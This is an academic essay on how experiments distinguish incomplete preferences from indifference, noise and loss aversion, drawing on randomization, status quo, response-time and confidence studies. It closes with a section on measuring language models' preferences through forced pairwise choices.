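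Some models of complete preferences can also explain why a person would choose at random in several rows. Someone who dislikes unknown odds may value the random device because it gives her the known urn half the time and still leaves some chance of the other. In the second part of the published experiment, Cettolin and Riedl therefore asked subjects what they would pay to use the device. Someone with a complete ranking can be indifferent in only one row, so if she chooses the device in several, she must strictly prefer it in all but one and should pay at least a little for it there. They took a price of zero as a sign of incompleteness.

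Cettolin and Riedl's reasoning is nearly the reverse of that of Ong and Qiu, who infer indecision from a positive price. Ong and Qiu assume that people resolve their conflicts by the cautious maxmin rule, which makes mixtures valuable. Cettolin and Riedl do not need that rule, since someone who can't rank two options may take a free toss and see no reason to pay for it. Their inference better distinguishes incompleteness from a taste for mixtures, although someone who values the mixture at less than the smallest fee will also seem to have a price of zero.

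Qiu, Li and colleagues instead charged subjects a small fee to choose an option themselves, and let them have a computer pick one at random for free. Most subjects randomized. This design can detect people who can't rank the options but wouldn't pay for a coin toss. However, someone with a complete ranking would also avoid the fee when the options are close in value. If choosing costs 10 cents, she should let the computer pick whenever the options differ by less than 20 cents in either direction, a range 40 cents wide.

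### What complete preferences cannot produce

In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) worked out what behaviour very broad classes of complete preferences permit and looked for behaviour outside those limits, instead of testing one rival model at a time. In each round, subjects saw two shapes and could bet on which was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. Everyone wants the prize, so any incompleteness in their preferences must come from their beliefs about the shapes.

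Subjects answered three questions in each round. In the first, they compared a bet on the left shape with lotteries that had known chances of winning the same prize. They could also report a range of chances over which a 50-50 draw would decide between the bet and the lottery. The second question was the same, but for the bet on the right shape. In the third, they chose between the two bets or set a probability of receiving each.

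Suppose a subject reports a range from 45% to 55% for both bets. If her preferences are complete and convex, this leads to a contradiction:

1. Offered a lottery with a 55% chance, she takes an even draw between it and the left bet. If her ranking is complete, the draw must be at least as good as the lottery.
2. The same is true of an even draw between the lottery and the right bet.
3. By convexity, an even mixture of these two draws is also at least as good as the lottery.
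4. That mixture contains the two bets in equal shares, which win half the time whichever shape is larger. Its overall chance of winning is ½ × 55% + ½ × 50% = 52.5%.

So a 52.5% chance would have to be at least as good as a 55% chance. The first step of this argument fails for someone with incomplete preferences, because she may take the draw without finding it at least as good as the lottery. More generally, if both ranges have the same upper limit, complete and convex preferences require that limit to be at most 50%.

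Another condition connects the ranges to the direct choice. If a subject puts all the probability on the right shape, she should never want to mix that bet with a lottery that has less than a 50% chance of winning. She could have hedged better by giving the left shape a small probability, and she chose not to.

The 218 students in Halevy and colleagues' experiment behaved as expected utility predicts in 53% of rounds. In 41% they reported at least one range. Common models of aversion to unknown odds require the two upper limits to add up to at most 100%, but their sum averaged 126% in these rounds. Of these rounds, 90% violated the common models, and 43% violated even the broadest class of convex preferences. Students who did well on a quiz about the rules violated these restrictions almost as often as the rest.

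In the direct choice, subjects mixed in 63% of all rounds, which Halevy and colleagues divide into three groups:

| Explanation for mixing | What the subject reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | exactly 50% for each bet | 32% |
| Hedging | other answers within the limits of complete, convex preferences | 38% |
| Incompleteness | answers outside those limits | 30% |

They describe the last figure as a lower bound, since people with incomplete preferences may also give answers that a complete ranking permits. This is true, but answers outside the limits need not come from incompleteness. For example, a subject breaks the limits if she reports a range of 60% to 80% for the right shape but still gives the left shape a 40% chance in the direct choice. She believes that right has at least a 60% chance, so she can rank the bets, and in Bewley's model she should put everything on right.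 The published percentages imply that at least two-fifths of the rounds in the incompleteness group involve a conflict of this kind. Those subjects may have been hedging out of habit or using the sliders inconsistently.

Other parts of the data fit incompleteness better. Bewley's model predicts that the four limits a subject reports will average 50%, and in rounds with a range, 51% of the averages were between 49% and 51%. In one round subjects compared two squares, and in another they compared two rectangles with almost the same areas. They picked the larger shape about equally often, 58% of the time with squares and 55% with rectangles. With the squares, half of the subjects put each bet at exactly 50% and 32% gave a range. With the rectangles, 18% put each bet at 50% and 54% gave a range. The judgements were about equally hard, but subjects more often treated the squares as a tie and the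 rectangles as something they couldn't assess.

Halevy and colleagues also tested whether people choose their ranges to minimize their largest possible regret. A person who did this would report a range a third as wide as her range of beliefs, so it could never exceed about a third of the scale. The reported ranges averaged 27 points, and 73% of them violated the regret model's conditions.

### Offering people their own mixture

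The most direct way to test whether people want mixtures is to see whether they still want the ones they made. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) had 900 online participants set probabilities for two lotteries. He later let them mix again, this time between one of the original lotteries and the mixture they had made. Suppose someone gives lottery A a 70% chance and lottery B a 30% chance, and is later offered A alongside this mixture. If the mixture is her favourite, she should keep it and put no weight on A. If the 70% reflects how often A seems better to her, she should lean towards A again, because A is better than a mixture that contains some B.

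Participants mixed in about half of the cases in which they set probabilities. Less than 15% of those answers fitted a convex taste for mixtures, while 75% to 80% fitted a noisy preference for one lottery. Adeney counted a weight of 0% or 10% on the original lottery as convex. Those are 2 of the 11 possible answers, so random answers would count as convex 18% of the time, and people kept their own mixtures less often than that. Random answers would fit the noisy pattern roughly half the time, well below the observed share.

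Hedging does not easily explain these results. Neither does the cautious form of incompleteness that Ong and Qiu assume, because someone who follows the maxmin rule should also keep her best mixture. The results do not rule out incompleteness without that rule. Adeney measured incompleteness by whether people skipped the question and accepted a substitute lottery fixed in advance, which they did 10% to 15% of the time. But he did not tell them what the substitute was, and someone who can't rank two lotteries might reasonably prefer a mixture of those two to a lottery she knows nothing about. People who wanted to avoid responsibility also had a reason to skip.

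## Staying with the status quo

Someone who already holds one of two options she can't rank can keep it instead of deferring or tossing a coin. Under Bewley's inertia assumption, an agent leaves the status quo only for something it prefers, so she will keep what she has.

Suppose the woman who finds every weight on pay from 0.3 to 0.7 reasonable already works at job A, at (60, 40), when she gets an offer of job B, at (40, 60). She can't rank the jobs, so she stays. If she had started at B, she would have turned down A for the same reason. For her to switch, B would need more than 8 extra points on both scores, the same improvement that would make her prefer B if she had neither job.

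When beliefs are uncertain, the rule produces a gap between buying and selling prices. Consider a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and a person who thinks any probability of rain from 30% to 70% is reasonable. She buys the ticket only for less than 30 cents, and once she owns it, she sells it only for more than 70 cents. Bewley also uses the rule to predict that two people who disagree about the weather will bet with each other only if the lowest probability one considers reasonable is above the highest the other considers reasonable. He thinks this explains why people disagree so often but bet so rarely.

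By contrast, someone who follows the maxmin rule judges each option by its worst reasonable case. She values the ticket at 30 cents whether or not she owns it, provided that nothing else she owns depends on the rain, so she would sell it for 31 cents.

Bewley treats inertia as an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not implied by it, so someone who switches between unranked options on a whim may still have incomplete preferences. The strictest version of the assumption covers only offers that the agent did not expect. Bewley saw that this makes laboratory tests difficult, because subjects expect further offers. He suggested showing people a photograph of a stranger and offering them a series of bets on the stranger's age, each as a replacement for the last bet they had accepted. He also suggested comparing what people at risk of losing their jobs would pay for insurance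 with what others would charge for it, but thought this experiment would be "fraught with ambiguities".

### One set of preferences or several

Behavioural economists usually explain attachment to the status quo by assuming that a person's preferences change with her possessions. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats the same person with different possessions as several different people. This makes it impossible to judge whether a decision made her better or worse off, and makes many claims about her preferences untestable. If her preferences are incomplete, they can stay the same when her possessions change. Her attachment to the status quo is then compatible with self-interest, and there is no reason to expect it to disappear.

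Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, combine an incomplete ranking with a complete one. A person who holds an option first discards every alternative that does not beat it on all of her criteria. If any alternatives remain, she picks the best of them according to the complete ranking. If she has no status quo, she uses only the complete ranking. The incompleteness therefore affects her choice only when she already holds something, and a sweetener test on a fresh choice would not detect it. Their later paper, *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013), models attachment to the status quo as maximizing utility under psychological constraints that depend on what the person holds. Economists can thus describe much the same behaviour with or without an incomplete ranking.

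Inertia can also affect choices between options that nobody owns. *Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences* (Mu, 2021) studies a person who works through a list and keeps her current option unless the next one is better. Suppose A+ is better than A, and B is unranked against both. She ends up with A+ if the list is A, B, A+, but with B if the list is B, A, A+. Someone who favours the first item on a list may therefore have incomplete preferences, or she may just be biased towards whatever comes first.

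### Mugs, chocolate and inherited shares

The economist Jack Knetsch ran the best-known exchange experiment in 1989. He gave each of 76 students a coffee mug and later offered to swap it for a large bar of Swiss chocolate, and 89% kept the mug. Another 87 students started with the chocolate, and 90% kept it. Of 55 students who chose between the two without owning either, 56% took the mug.

The first two groups should have had similar tastes, so these figures put a lower limit on inertia. If 89% of people would keep a mug and 90% would keep chocolate, at least 79% would keep whichever they were given. A complete ranking that ignores ownership could explain this only if most students were so close to indifferent that a trivial reason to stay was enough. Knetsch's offer did not include a sweetener, which could have revealed such near-ties.

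Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, found a much smaller effect in hypothetical decisions. They gave questionnaires to 486 students, most of them in business school. In one version of a problem, the students had inherited money and had to invest it. In other versions, they had inherited a portfolio already largely invested in one of the options, and were told that the taxes and commissions on any change were insignificant. When the choice was between two companies' shares, 40% of students picked the high-risk company if they had inherited cash, 56% if they had inherited its shares and 37% if they had inherited the other company's shares.

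Across all their problems, they found that if a share N of students chose an option in the neutral version, about 0.17 + 0.83N chose it when it was the status quo. If two candidates would otherwise split the vote evenly, this formula gives the incumbent 59% and the challenger 41%. The formula would hold if 17% of students kept whatever they were given and the rest chose as they would have anyway.

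Samuelson and Zeckhauser say that the status quo bias was weaker when people had stronger preferences. Their main evidence is that popular options gained less from being the status quo. But this would happen even if strength of preference made no difference, because fewer people would otherwise have chosen something else. If people stuck with the status quo mainly because their preferences were incomplete, the bias should be concentrated among those who found the options hard to compare, but the formula can't be used to check this.

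Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaire always listed the status quo first but varied the order in the neutral version, so some of the 17% may have favoured whichever option came first. Psychologists later repeated four of the problems and found strong support for the bias in those about budgets, investments and jobs, but not in the one about the colour of a car.

In another task, students chose a small or large fleet for an airline and then chose again for the following year, when the economic forecast had changed. They could switch at no cost. When the forecast was bad, 57% of the students who had first seen a good forecast chose the large fleet, compared with 43% of the students who saw the bad forecast first. The two groups had only 28 and 23 students, so a difference this large could easily be due to chance.

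### Buying and selling prices

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also asked students to imagine running a consulting firm that could move between an older building and a newer, better located one. The students would pay a premium of about 10% of the newer building's rent to move into it, but wanted a 22% rent reduction to move to the older one. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler found a similar gap with real mugs in 1990. Owners wanted about $7 to sell a mug, while buyers would pay about $3.

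In 1994, Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes examined whether imprecise preferences could account for the gap between people's buying and selling prices. If any value from $3 to $7 seems reasonable to someone, she can be sure of a good deal only by paying less than $3 or receiving more than $7. If imprecision explains the gap, the range of prices at which she reports being unsure should be about as wide as the gap. A wider gap would need an additional cause, such as a dislike of losses.

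Kahneman and colleagues had another group who owned no mug and chose between receiving one and receiving money. These people also valued the mug at about $3. This is hard for the imprecision account to explain. Neither option was their status quo, so if each person's value for the mug ranged from $3 to $7, one would expect their answers to be spread across that range. The result fits the view that owners dislike giving up a mug. People with imprecise values could still produce it if they chose money whenever they were unsure.

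### Refusing a bonus to switch

People may refuse a swap to avoid regret, even when a bonus rules out indifference as the reason. Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter gave people lottery tickets and then offered them a small bonus to exchange their tickets for others. Fewer than half agreed, compared with over 90% when the objects were pens. Someone who knows that two tickets have the same chance of the same prize has no other difference to weigh, so incomplete preferences don't explain the refusals. Bar-Hillel and Neter attribute them to the regret people imagine feeling if their original ticket won.

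In *Does uncertainty cause inertia in decision making?*, Sautua (2017) tried to separate regret from indecision. He randomly gave each participant one of two simple gambles for real money and offered a small bonus for switching to the other. The two gambles were either equally risky, with known odds, or equally ambiguous, with unknown odds. Each participant faced only one condition, so no one's answer in one condition could influence their answer in another.

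The conditions matter because the possible causes of inertia make different predictions:

- An indifferent person takes the bonus in every condition.
- Someone with Bewley's incomplete preferences takes it when the odds are known and equal, because the other gamble plus the bonus is then better under the only probability she considers. When the odds are unknown, she may think that her own gamble could be the likelier winner, and keep it.
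- Someone who fears regret may keep her gamble in either condition, because the one she gives up could win.

Sautua found substantial inertia and concluded that fear of regret and indecision due to ambiguity were equally important causes. Participants were randomly assigned their starting gamble, so the inertia cannot be explained by most people starting with the gamble they liked better. Those who refused the bonus for switching were not indifferent, provided they noticed it and wanted the money. This is better evidence for incomplete preferences than Knetsch's exchanges, which also assigned the starting option but offered no bonus, so participants may have kept it because they were nearly indifferent.

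The split between the two causes is less certain. Regret may be stronger when the odds are unknown, since a person who gives up the winning gamble may think she should have guessed. Some of the extra inertia under ambiguity would then come from regret too. Apart from any effect on regret, unknown odds can produce inertia only through imprecise beliefs, so the experiment provides little evidence about people with imprecise tastes, such as the woman with the two jobs.

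In a companion experiment, Sautua (2016) let people divide their stake among gambles, and found that they did so more often and more persistently under ambiguity than under risk. The difference came from people who stuck with a status quo gamble when they could not divide their stake. This links inertia to the mixing in the randomization experiments, and Sautua reports that the major theories of choice under ambiguity can't account for the pattern.

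### Unknown odds on one side or both

People usually prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds. But *Ambiguity Seeking as a Result of the Status Quo Bias* (Roca, Hogarth and Maule, 2006) found in three experiments that people who already held the bet with unknown odds preferred to keep it. This was true with and without real incentives, and whether the experimenter had assigned the bet or the participants had chosen it.

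Bewley's theory predicts that people will stay with the status quo in cases where maxmin predicts they will switch. Suppose someone holds a bet on an urn that, as far as she can tell, has between 38 and 62 winning balls out of 100, and she can swap it for a bet on an urn with exactly 50. Under maxmin, she values her bet as if the urn had only 38 winning balls, so she swaps. Under Bewley's rule, she keeps her bet because the urn might have 62. She would also keep the bet on the known urn if she had started with that one.

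*The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* (Maltz and Romagnoli, 2015) fits the theory less well. It reports a bias towards the status quo when only one of the two options was ambiguous, whichever it was, but none when both were ambiguous or neither was. Bewley's rule explains three of these four cases, but it predicts inertia when both options are ambiguous, unless people regard the two options' unknown odds as the same. Maltz and Romagnoli say that neither his model nor loss aversion predicts their findings. Sautua did find inertia between two equally ambiguous gambles, so it remains unsettled whether people favour the status quo when both options are ambiguous.

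### Why loss aversion can look the same

Loss aversion means that people give losses more weight than gains of the same size, and it is the most common explanation of exchange experiments. In the example of the two jobs, it can match incompleteness exactly. Suppose another woman always gives pay and free time equal weight, but counts every loss 2⅓ times. If she leaves A for B with s extra points on both scores, she gains 20 + s points of free time and loses 20 − s points of pay. She accepts if

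20 + s > 2⅓ × (20 − s),

which means that s must be more than 8. The woman with weights from 0.3 to 0.7 needs exactly the same sweetener. The two women would agree on every swap that trades pay against free time, so no set of such swaps can tell them apart, however many sweeteners the experimenter tries.

The two women differ when neither has a job yet. The loss-averse woman finds jobs A and B equally good, so she takes whichever one the experimenter improves. The woman with a range of weights may still have no preference after a small improvement to one of the jobs.

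Offering someone who holds A an improved version of A makes other explanations easier to separate. Switching costs, such as paperwork, should deter her from any swap whose benefit is smaller than the cost, even if she knows exactly what she wants. An inattentive person may overlook the offer. People may also take a default as advice. *On Deciding When to Decide* (Gilboa and Wang, 2017) points out that an employee who knows little about pensions may do well to accept the default contribution if she believes that a benevolent administration chose it because it suits most people. Assigning the default by a coin toss that she can see would remove that reason.

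In the table, A and B are closely matched, she holds A in the first two cases, and B+ is B with a small sweetener.

| Explanation | Offered A+ for A | Offered B+ for A | Choosing afresh between A and B+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompleteness with inertia | swaps | keeps A | may have no preference |
| Indifference | swaps | swaps | takes B+ |
| Loss aversion | swaps | keeps A | takes B+ |
| Switching costs | swaps if the gain exceeds the cost | swaps if the gain exceeds the cost | takes B+ |
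| Inattention to offers | may keep A | may keep A | takes B+ |
| Default taken as advice | swaps | may keep A | has no advice and may be unsure |

Under Bewley's rule, adding options can never make someone stay with the status quo when she would otherwise have left it, because any option that beat it before still does. Yet *Limited attention and status quo bias* (Dean, Kıbrıs and Masatlioglu, 2017) cites findings that the bias is more common in larger choice sets. The paper explains this with a model in which the status quo constrains people's choices and draws their attention. A person facing many options may overlook one she would have switched to.

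Someone might refuse to swap A for B+ and, when she starts with B, also refuse to swap it for A+. If she noticed both offers and the sweetener outweighed the trouble of switching, no complete ranking that ignores what she holds can explain both refusals. Her ranking may be incomplete, or it may be complete but change with what she owns. To find out which, an experimenter has to remove the status quo and repeat the sweetener test.

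## Response times, confidence and variability as markers of hard choices

Experimenters can learn more from a choice if they time it, ask how sure the subject is, or repeat the question later. Suppose the woman with the two job offers thinks for a long time, says she is unsure, and picks the other job when asked again. The choice was evidently hard for her, but that may be because the jobs are nearly tied in her ranking or because she can't rank them at all.

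### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists often explain slow choices with the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. It treats deliberation as a running tally of evidence that starts at zero, rises with evidence for A and falls with evidence for B. The chooser takes A when the tally reaches an upper boundary b, and B when it reaches −b. In each short moment dt, the tally changes by

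dX = v dt + σ dW,

where dW is random noise, σ sets the size of the noise, and v is the drift, the average push towards A. The drift is proportional to the difference in value between the options:

v = z × (u(A) − u(B)).

A constant τ covers the time needed to read the question and press a button. From these assumptions it follows that

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv/σ²)),

mean time = τ + (b/v) × tanh(bv/σ²),

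where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows from zero. As v shrinks to zero, the mean time rises to its maximum, τ + b²/σ².

Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, fitted this model to people choosing between $25 immediately and a larger sum later. They estimated b = 1.33, z = 0.09 and τ = 0.11 seconds for the group as a whole. With σ set to 1, these values give the following predictions.

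| A's lead over B in value | Share choosing A | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 99% | 0.84 s |
| $10 | 92% | 1.34 s |
| $5 | 77% | 1.69 s |
| $1 | 56% | 1.87 s |
| none | 50% | 1.88 s |

As the lead shrinks, choices slow down and approach an even split. Response times in the last two rows differ by only a hundredth of a second, so they can't distinguish an exact tie from a very small lead.

Choice shares alone can't distinguish a strong preference from careful choosing. In the drift-diffusion model, if one person's boundaries are twice as far apart as another's and her drift is half as strong, both choose A equally often, but she deliberates four times as long. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that without response times, the model reduces to the logit model, a random utility model that economists use widely. Like the logit model, the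 drift-diffusion model assumes a complete ranking, but it also describes how noise affects the time a choice takes.

*Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (2016) shows that the model, in its simplest form, predicts the same average response time whichever option a person chooses. But Konovalov and Krajbich found that people were slower when they chose against their estimated preferences, even when the difference in value between the options was the same. The model can fit this finding if the drift varies from one occasion to the next, or if the tally starts closer to the option the person usually prefers.

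### Strength of preference from a single answer

Konovalov and Krajbich analysed choices about risk, waiting for money and sharing money with a stranger. In all three, people were slowest when the two options were equally attractive according to their estimated preferences.

In one experiment, 61 people first decided whether to accept an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Someone who gives losses 1.6 times as much weight as gains should be indifferent. The 44 people who declined probably weigh losses more heavily than that, but this choice alone doesn't show how much more. Those who declined faster tended to show more loss aversion across all 30 of their choices (the rank correlation between response time and loss aversion was −0.43). Konovalov and Krajbich also estimated preferences without looking at what people chose. They took the slowest tenth of each person's decisions, calculated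 the preferences that would have made the person indifferent in each, and averaged the results. These averages had correlations of between 0.44 and 0.71 with estimates based on people's choices.

Slow choices were also less stable. In the risk experiment that presented every problem twice, people took a median of 2.36 seconds to make choices they later reversed and 1.4 seconds to make those they repeated. In the experiment about waiting for money, the medians were 1.36 and 1.17 seconds.

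Comparisons between people are less reliable, because a slow answer may come from a cautious person or a slow reader. Konovalov and Krajbich also described each person's preferences in each task by a single number, such as the weight she gives to losses. That number implies an exact point of indifference, whether or not she has one. Someone who finds a range of weights reasonable should choose slowly across that range, but noise also makes someone with an exact point of indifference choose slowly over a range around it. In the table, a $5 lead for one option shortens the average response time by only a tenth.

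### Correcting for uneven noise

Response times can prevent a mistaken inference from choice shares. In *Time Will Tell* (2018; journal version 2021), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer show that researchers can infer nothing about a person's underlying preference from choice shares without making assumptions about the noise. In their example, a person whose attitude to risk varies chooses between a 5% chance of $20 and a sure $1. She takes the dollar 60% of the time. But the lottery's utility is 2.31 higher than the dollar's when she is at her boldest, and only 0.83 lower when she is at her most cautious. On average the lottery's utility is slightly higher, so a researcher who assumes symmetric noise will wrongly conclude that she prefers the dollar.

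Alós-Ferrer and colleagues replace assumptions about the shape of the noise with the assumption that people choose faster when they feel a larger difference in utility at that moment. Let p be the share of choices that go to A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of her A choices and B choices that she makes within t seconds. They prove that A's average utility is at least as high as B's if

F_B(t) ≤ p/(1 − p) × F_A(t) for every t.

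The condition is that, for any time limit, at least as many of the choices made within it favour A as favour B. In the lottery example, people choose the dollar more often overall, but the fastest choices all favour the lottery. Neither option meets the condition, so the researcher draws no conclusion rather than risk a wrong one.

If someone chooses two options equally often and the response times for both have the same distribution, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this revealed indifference. But someone who can't rank two jobs might produce exactly the same data by picking on a whim. All the models they consider give each option a definite average utility, so their method cannot show that two options are unranked.

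Another of their results lets researchers rank options that a person has never compared. If she chooses A over B slowly and A over a third option quickly, B must be closer to A in value, so she should prefer B to the third option. The result requires symmetric noise and specifies which percentile of the times to compare. It fails for someone who can't rank some pairs of options. Suppose the woman slowly chooses job A, at (60, 40), over job B, at (40, 60), and quickly chooses A over a worse version of it, at (55, 35). Her response times suggest that she prefers B to the worse A. But with a weight of 0.3 on pay, B scores 54 and the worse A scores 41, and with a weight of 0.7 the scores are 46 and 49, so she can't rank them. She made the second choice quickly because A was better on both counts, although only by 5 points.

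*ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a sign of preference strength when training reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score an AI system's outputs. If people are sometimes slow because the considerations conflict, this method may treat a conflict as a weak preference.

### How sure people say they are

Researchers can also ask people how confident they are. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, did this in online experiments with more than 3,000 participants. Participants stated what a lottery was worth to them, then said how certain they were, in percent, that its true value to them was within a $1 window around their answer. They were less than fully certain in over 80% of these decisions. Participants who were uncertain about one decision tended to be uncertain about others of the same kind (a correlation of about 0.7).

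Reported certainty may measure noise in people's decisions, since participants who were less certain varied their answers more when the same problem came up again. When Enke and Graeber made some lotteries harder to value, for instance by replacing numbers with algebraic expressions, reported uncertainty rose. Less certain participants responded less to the probabilities, as if unlikely prizes were more likely than they were and likely prizes less likely. When participants were fully certain, the median valuation showed almost no such distortion. Enke and Graeber's *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* uses the same idea to help explain why people treat long and short delays too much alike.

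Enke and Graeber define cognitive uncertainty as doubt about which decision would maximize one's expected utility, which implies that such a decision exists. But people can report low confidence, or answer "not sure" in a price list, either because their ranking has a gap or because they know an exact value only roughly. Enke and Graeber call their measure a composite that may reflect uncertain preferences, imperfect perception and trouble with the arithmetic, among other things. They cite Butler and Loomes (2007) and the price-list experiment by Cubitt and colleagues as earlier evidence that people are aware of noise in their own choices.

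A recent experiment supports only part of their account. In *Inflation expectations and cognitive uncertainty* (2026), Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich asked 1,036 Americans to predict inflation, showed them a professional forecast, and let them revise their predictions. People revised less when the forecast came in a more complicated form, as Enke and Graeber's theory predicts, but they didn't report significantly more uncertainty. They reported uncertainty by estimating how often a prediction would be off by more than one percentage point, so their answers also reflect how unpredictable inflation is, which may have hidden a small effect. The experiment concerned beliefs and doesn't directly test uncertainty about preferences, but it gives some reason to doubt that people notice every increase in difficulty that affects their decisions.

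### When a near-tie and a conflict look alike

Slow, unsure and variable choices are consistent with both a near-tie and a conflict between things a person cares about. Suppose the woman's attention moves between pay, which pushes her towards A, and free time, which pushes her towards B. If the two pushes balance, the tally makes little progress towards either job for a while, and she chooses slowly and unpredictably even though neither push is weak. She may also see at once that she can't rank the jobs and quickly pick one, so a fast answer doesn't rule out a gap in her preferences.

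Nielsen and Rigotti timed the answers in their word-of-the-day experiment. People took an average of 8.84 seconds to report a strict preference, 9.73 seconds to call two gambles "exactly the same" and 10.49 seconds to answer "I don't know". This order is consistent with unranked pairs being the hardest, but the evidence is weak. "I don't know" was not significantly slower than a strict preference at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.076), and Nielsen and Rigotti report no test of whether it was slower than "exactly the same".

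The extra time also disappeared when the same people had to choose. They took 7.68 seconds over pairs they had been unable to rank and 7.59 seconds over pairs for which they had reported a strict preference (p = 0.867). If unranked pairs took longer to compare, some of the difference should have remained. People may have spent the extra time deciding whether "I don't know" was an acceptable answer.

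A sweetener could help to separate a near-tie from a conflict, but only if it is large enough. In the table of predictions, adding $1 to one of two tied options raises its share of choices only to 56% and barely shortens the response time. Someone who is still slow after a small improvement may therefore be slow because of noise around a tie, not conflict.

The experimenter can find a suitable size by offering A+ against A. Suppose the participant takes A+ almost every time and in under a second, as the table predicts for a $20 lead. If A and B are tied, A+ also leads B by $20, so she should choose it over B just as quickly and reliably. If she still hesitates and changes her answer, a tie with the same amount of noise in both comparisons can't explain her behavior.

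A defender of complete rankings could reply that comparisons between different kinds of jobs are noisier. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues allow each pair of options its own noise, so their models could fit this pattern. Choosing A+ over A is also unusually easy, because A+ is better in some respects and worse in none. A fairer control would have her choose between A+ and a third job that is similar but not identical to A and that she values about as much as A. She would then have to weigh small differences without trading much pay for much free time.

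The distance between options on their separate attributes provides another clue. In the basic drift-diffusion model, only the difference in overall value affects the drift, so two nearly identical jobs should take as long to compare as two very different jobs of equal value. If a person decides quickly between the near-identical jobs and slowly between the very different ones, even though she splits her choices evenly in both cases, closeness in value can't be the only thing that slows her down.

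Nielsen and Rigotti's data on distance are stronger than their data on time. For both reference gambles, the pairs that people said they couldn't rank were farther apart than the pairs they called "exactly the same", and the difference was highly significant. Someone who used both answers to mean "too close to call" would have had no reason to give one for similar gambles and the other for dissimilar ones. This doesn't prove that the distant pairs were unranked, since people may also find it harder to calculate what very different gambles are worth.

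### Reading variation as noise or as indifference

Many economists treat variation in choices as noise around a complete ranking, and they have good evidence that such rankings predict choices well. Konovalov and Krajbich's one-number descriptions agreed with 83% to 94% of people's choices, depending on the task. In a 1951 experiment, Mosteller and Nogee inferred indifference from bets that people accepted about half the time and used those bets to estimate utilities. In the remaining bets, people chose the better option more often when the estimated difference in utility was larger. A noisy ranking predicts this pattern, but incomplete preferences also allow it, because a large enough improvement to one option settles the choice.

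Practice also reduces the variation. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment with repeated menus of lotteries, 57.5% of subjects made choices that fit a ranking without ties in the final round, nearly twice as many as in the first round. They also decided faster. Some of the early inconsistency therefore came from inexperience, since a lasting gap in preferences should not shrink just because someone answers the same questions again. However, a person with a gap may adopt a rule for choosing and stick to it, which Nielsen and Rigotti consider reasonable. After enough rounds, such a person would look like someone who has discovered her true ranking.

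Other researchers interpret inconsistent choices as indifference. If someone picks A over B and later B over A, they infer that she is indifferent between the two. If she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, they infer that she is indifferent among all three. Davidson and Marschak expected this approach to make indifference "all-pervasive". Indifference is transitive, so it spreads from one pair to the next. If her choices vary between A and B and also between B and A+, this approach implies that she is indifferent between A and A+, even if she always picks A+ over A.

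Dohmen and Gerasimou address this warning with a computational check for such contradictions. They count every lottery a subject picked from a menu over the five rounds as acceptable to her at that menu. A computer then searches for the complete ranking, with or without ties, that comes closest to her choices. Each tie must also fit her decisions at other menus. About a quarter of the subjects followed such a ranking in all 75 decisions, and for about half of these subjects the ranking needed at least one tie between different lotteries.

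So indifference is far from universal under this method, and it can explain some variation that would otherwise look irrational. The method works less well when people make mistakes. Someone who prefers one lottery but picks the other by mistake 10% of the time has a 41% chance of varying her choice at least once in five rounds. If she does, the method treats both lotteries as acceptable. Her choices from other menus may reveal the false tie, but her ranking then no longer fits perfectly, and the imperfect fit doesn't show whether she made a mistake or has a gap in her preferences.

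## What forced choices from language models can show

Researchers who study language models' preferences usually force a choice and treat variation in the answers as noise around one complete ranking. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and showed pairs of them to 23 language models. Each prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually sent each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, then swapped the two outcomes and pooled the answers from both orders.

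### From pairs of outcomes to a utility scale

They fitted the pooled answers with a random utility model of a kind that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. Each outcome x has a utility that varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The utilities of different outcomes vary independently, and the language model picks whichever is higher at that moment. It follows that

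P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x's mean is half a unit higher than y's and both have a standard deviation of 1, the language model picks x 64% of the time. With standard deviations of 3, it picks x only 55% of the time.

Larger language models fitted this formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle. This is good evidence that a single scale predicts most of their choices, but it doesn't show that the scale covers every pair. The formula gives every outcome a mean, so the fitted ranking is complete regardless of the data. Mazeika and colleagues also scored the formula's predictions by whether they matched the more frequent choice, and we can learn little from that score about pairs that split almost evenly.

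Forced choices could still refute the formula. Suppose a language model splits evenly between jobs A and B, but picks A+ over A and B+ over B 98% of the time. If a sweetener raises an option's mean without changing its variance, the formula implies that the model will pick either A+ over B or B+ over A at least 98% of the time. Rates close to 50% in both comparisons would contradict the formula, however noisy the answers were.

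### Decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness

Mazeika and colleagues define completeness in the usual way, which allows for indifference. To measure it, however, they use the average confidence with which a language model picks one outcome over another, and they call this decisiveness. A later paper by Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, gives a formula for a version of it, the average over pairs of

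|2 × P(x over y) − 1|.

A pair of options scores 0 if the answers split evenly, 0.6 if they split 80 to 20, and 1 if they are unanimous. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models were more decisive. They interpreted this as "a form of emerging completeness", but added that the preferences might still be random arrangements.

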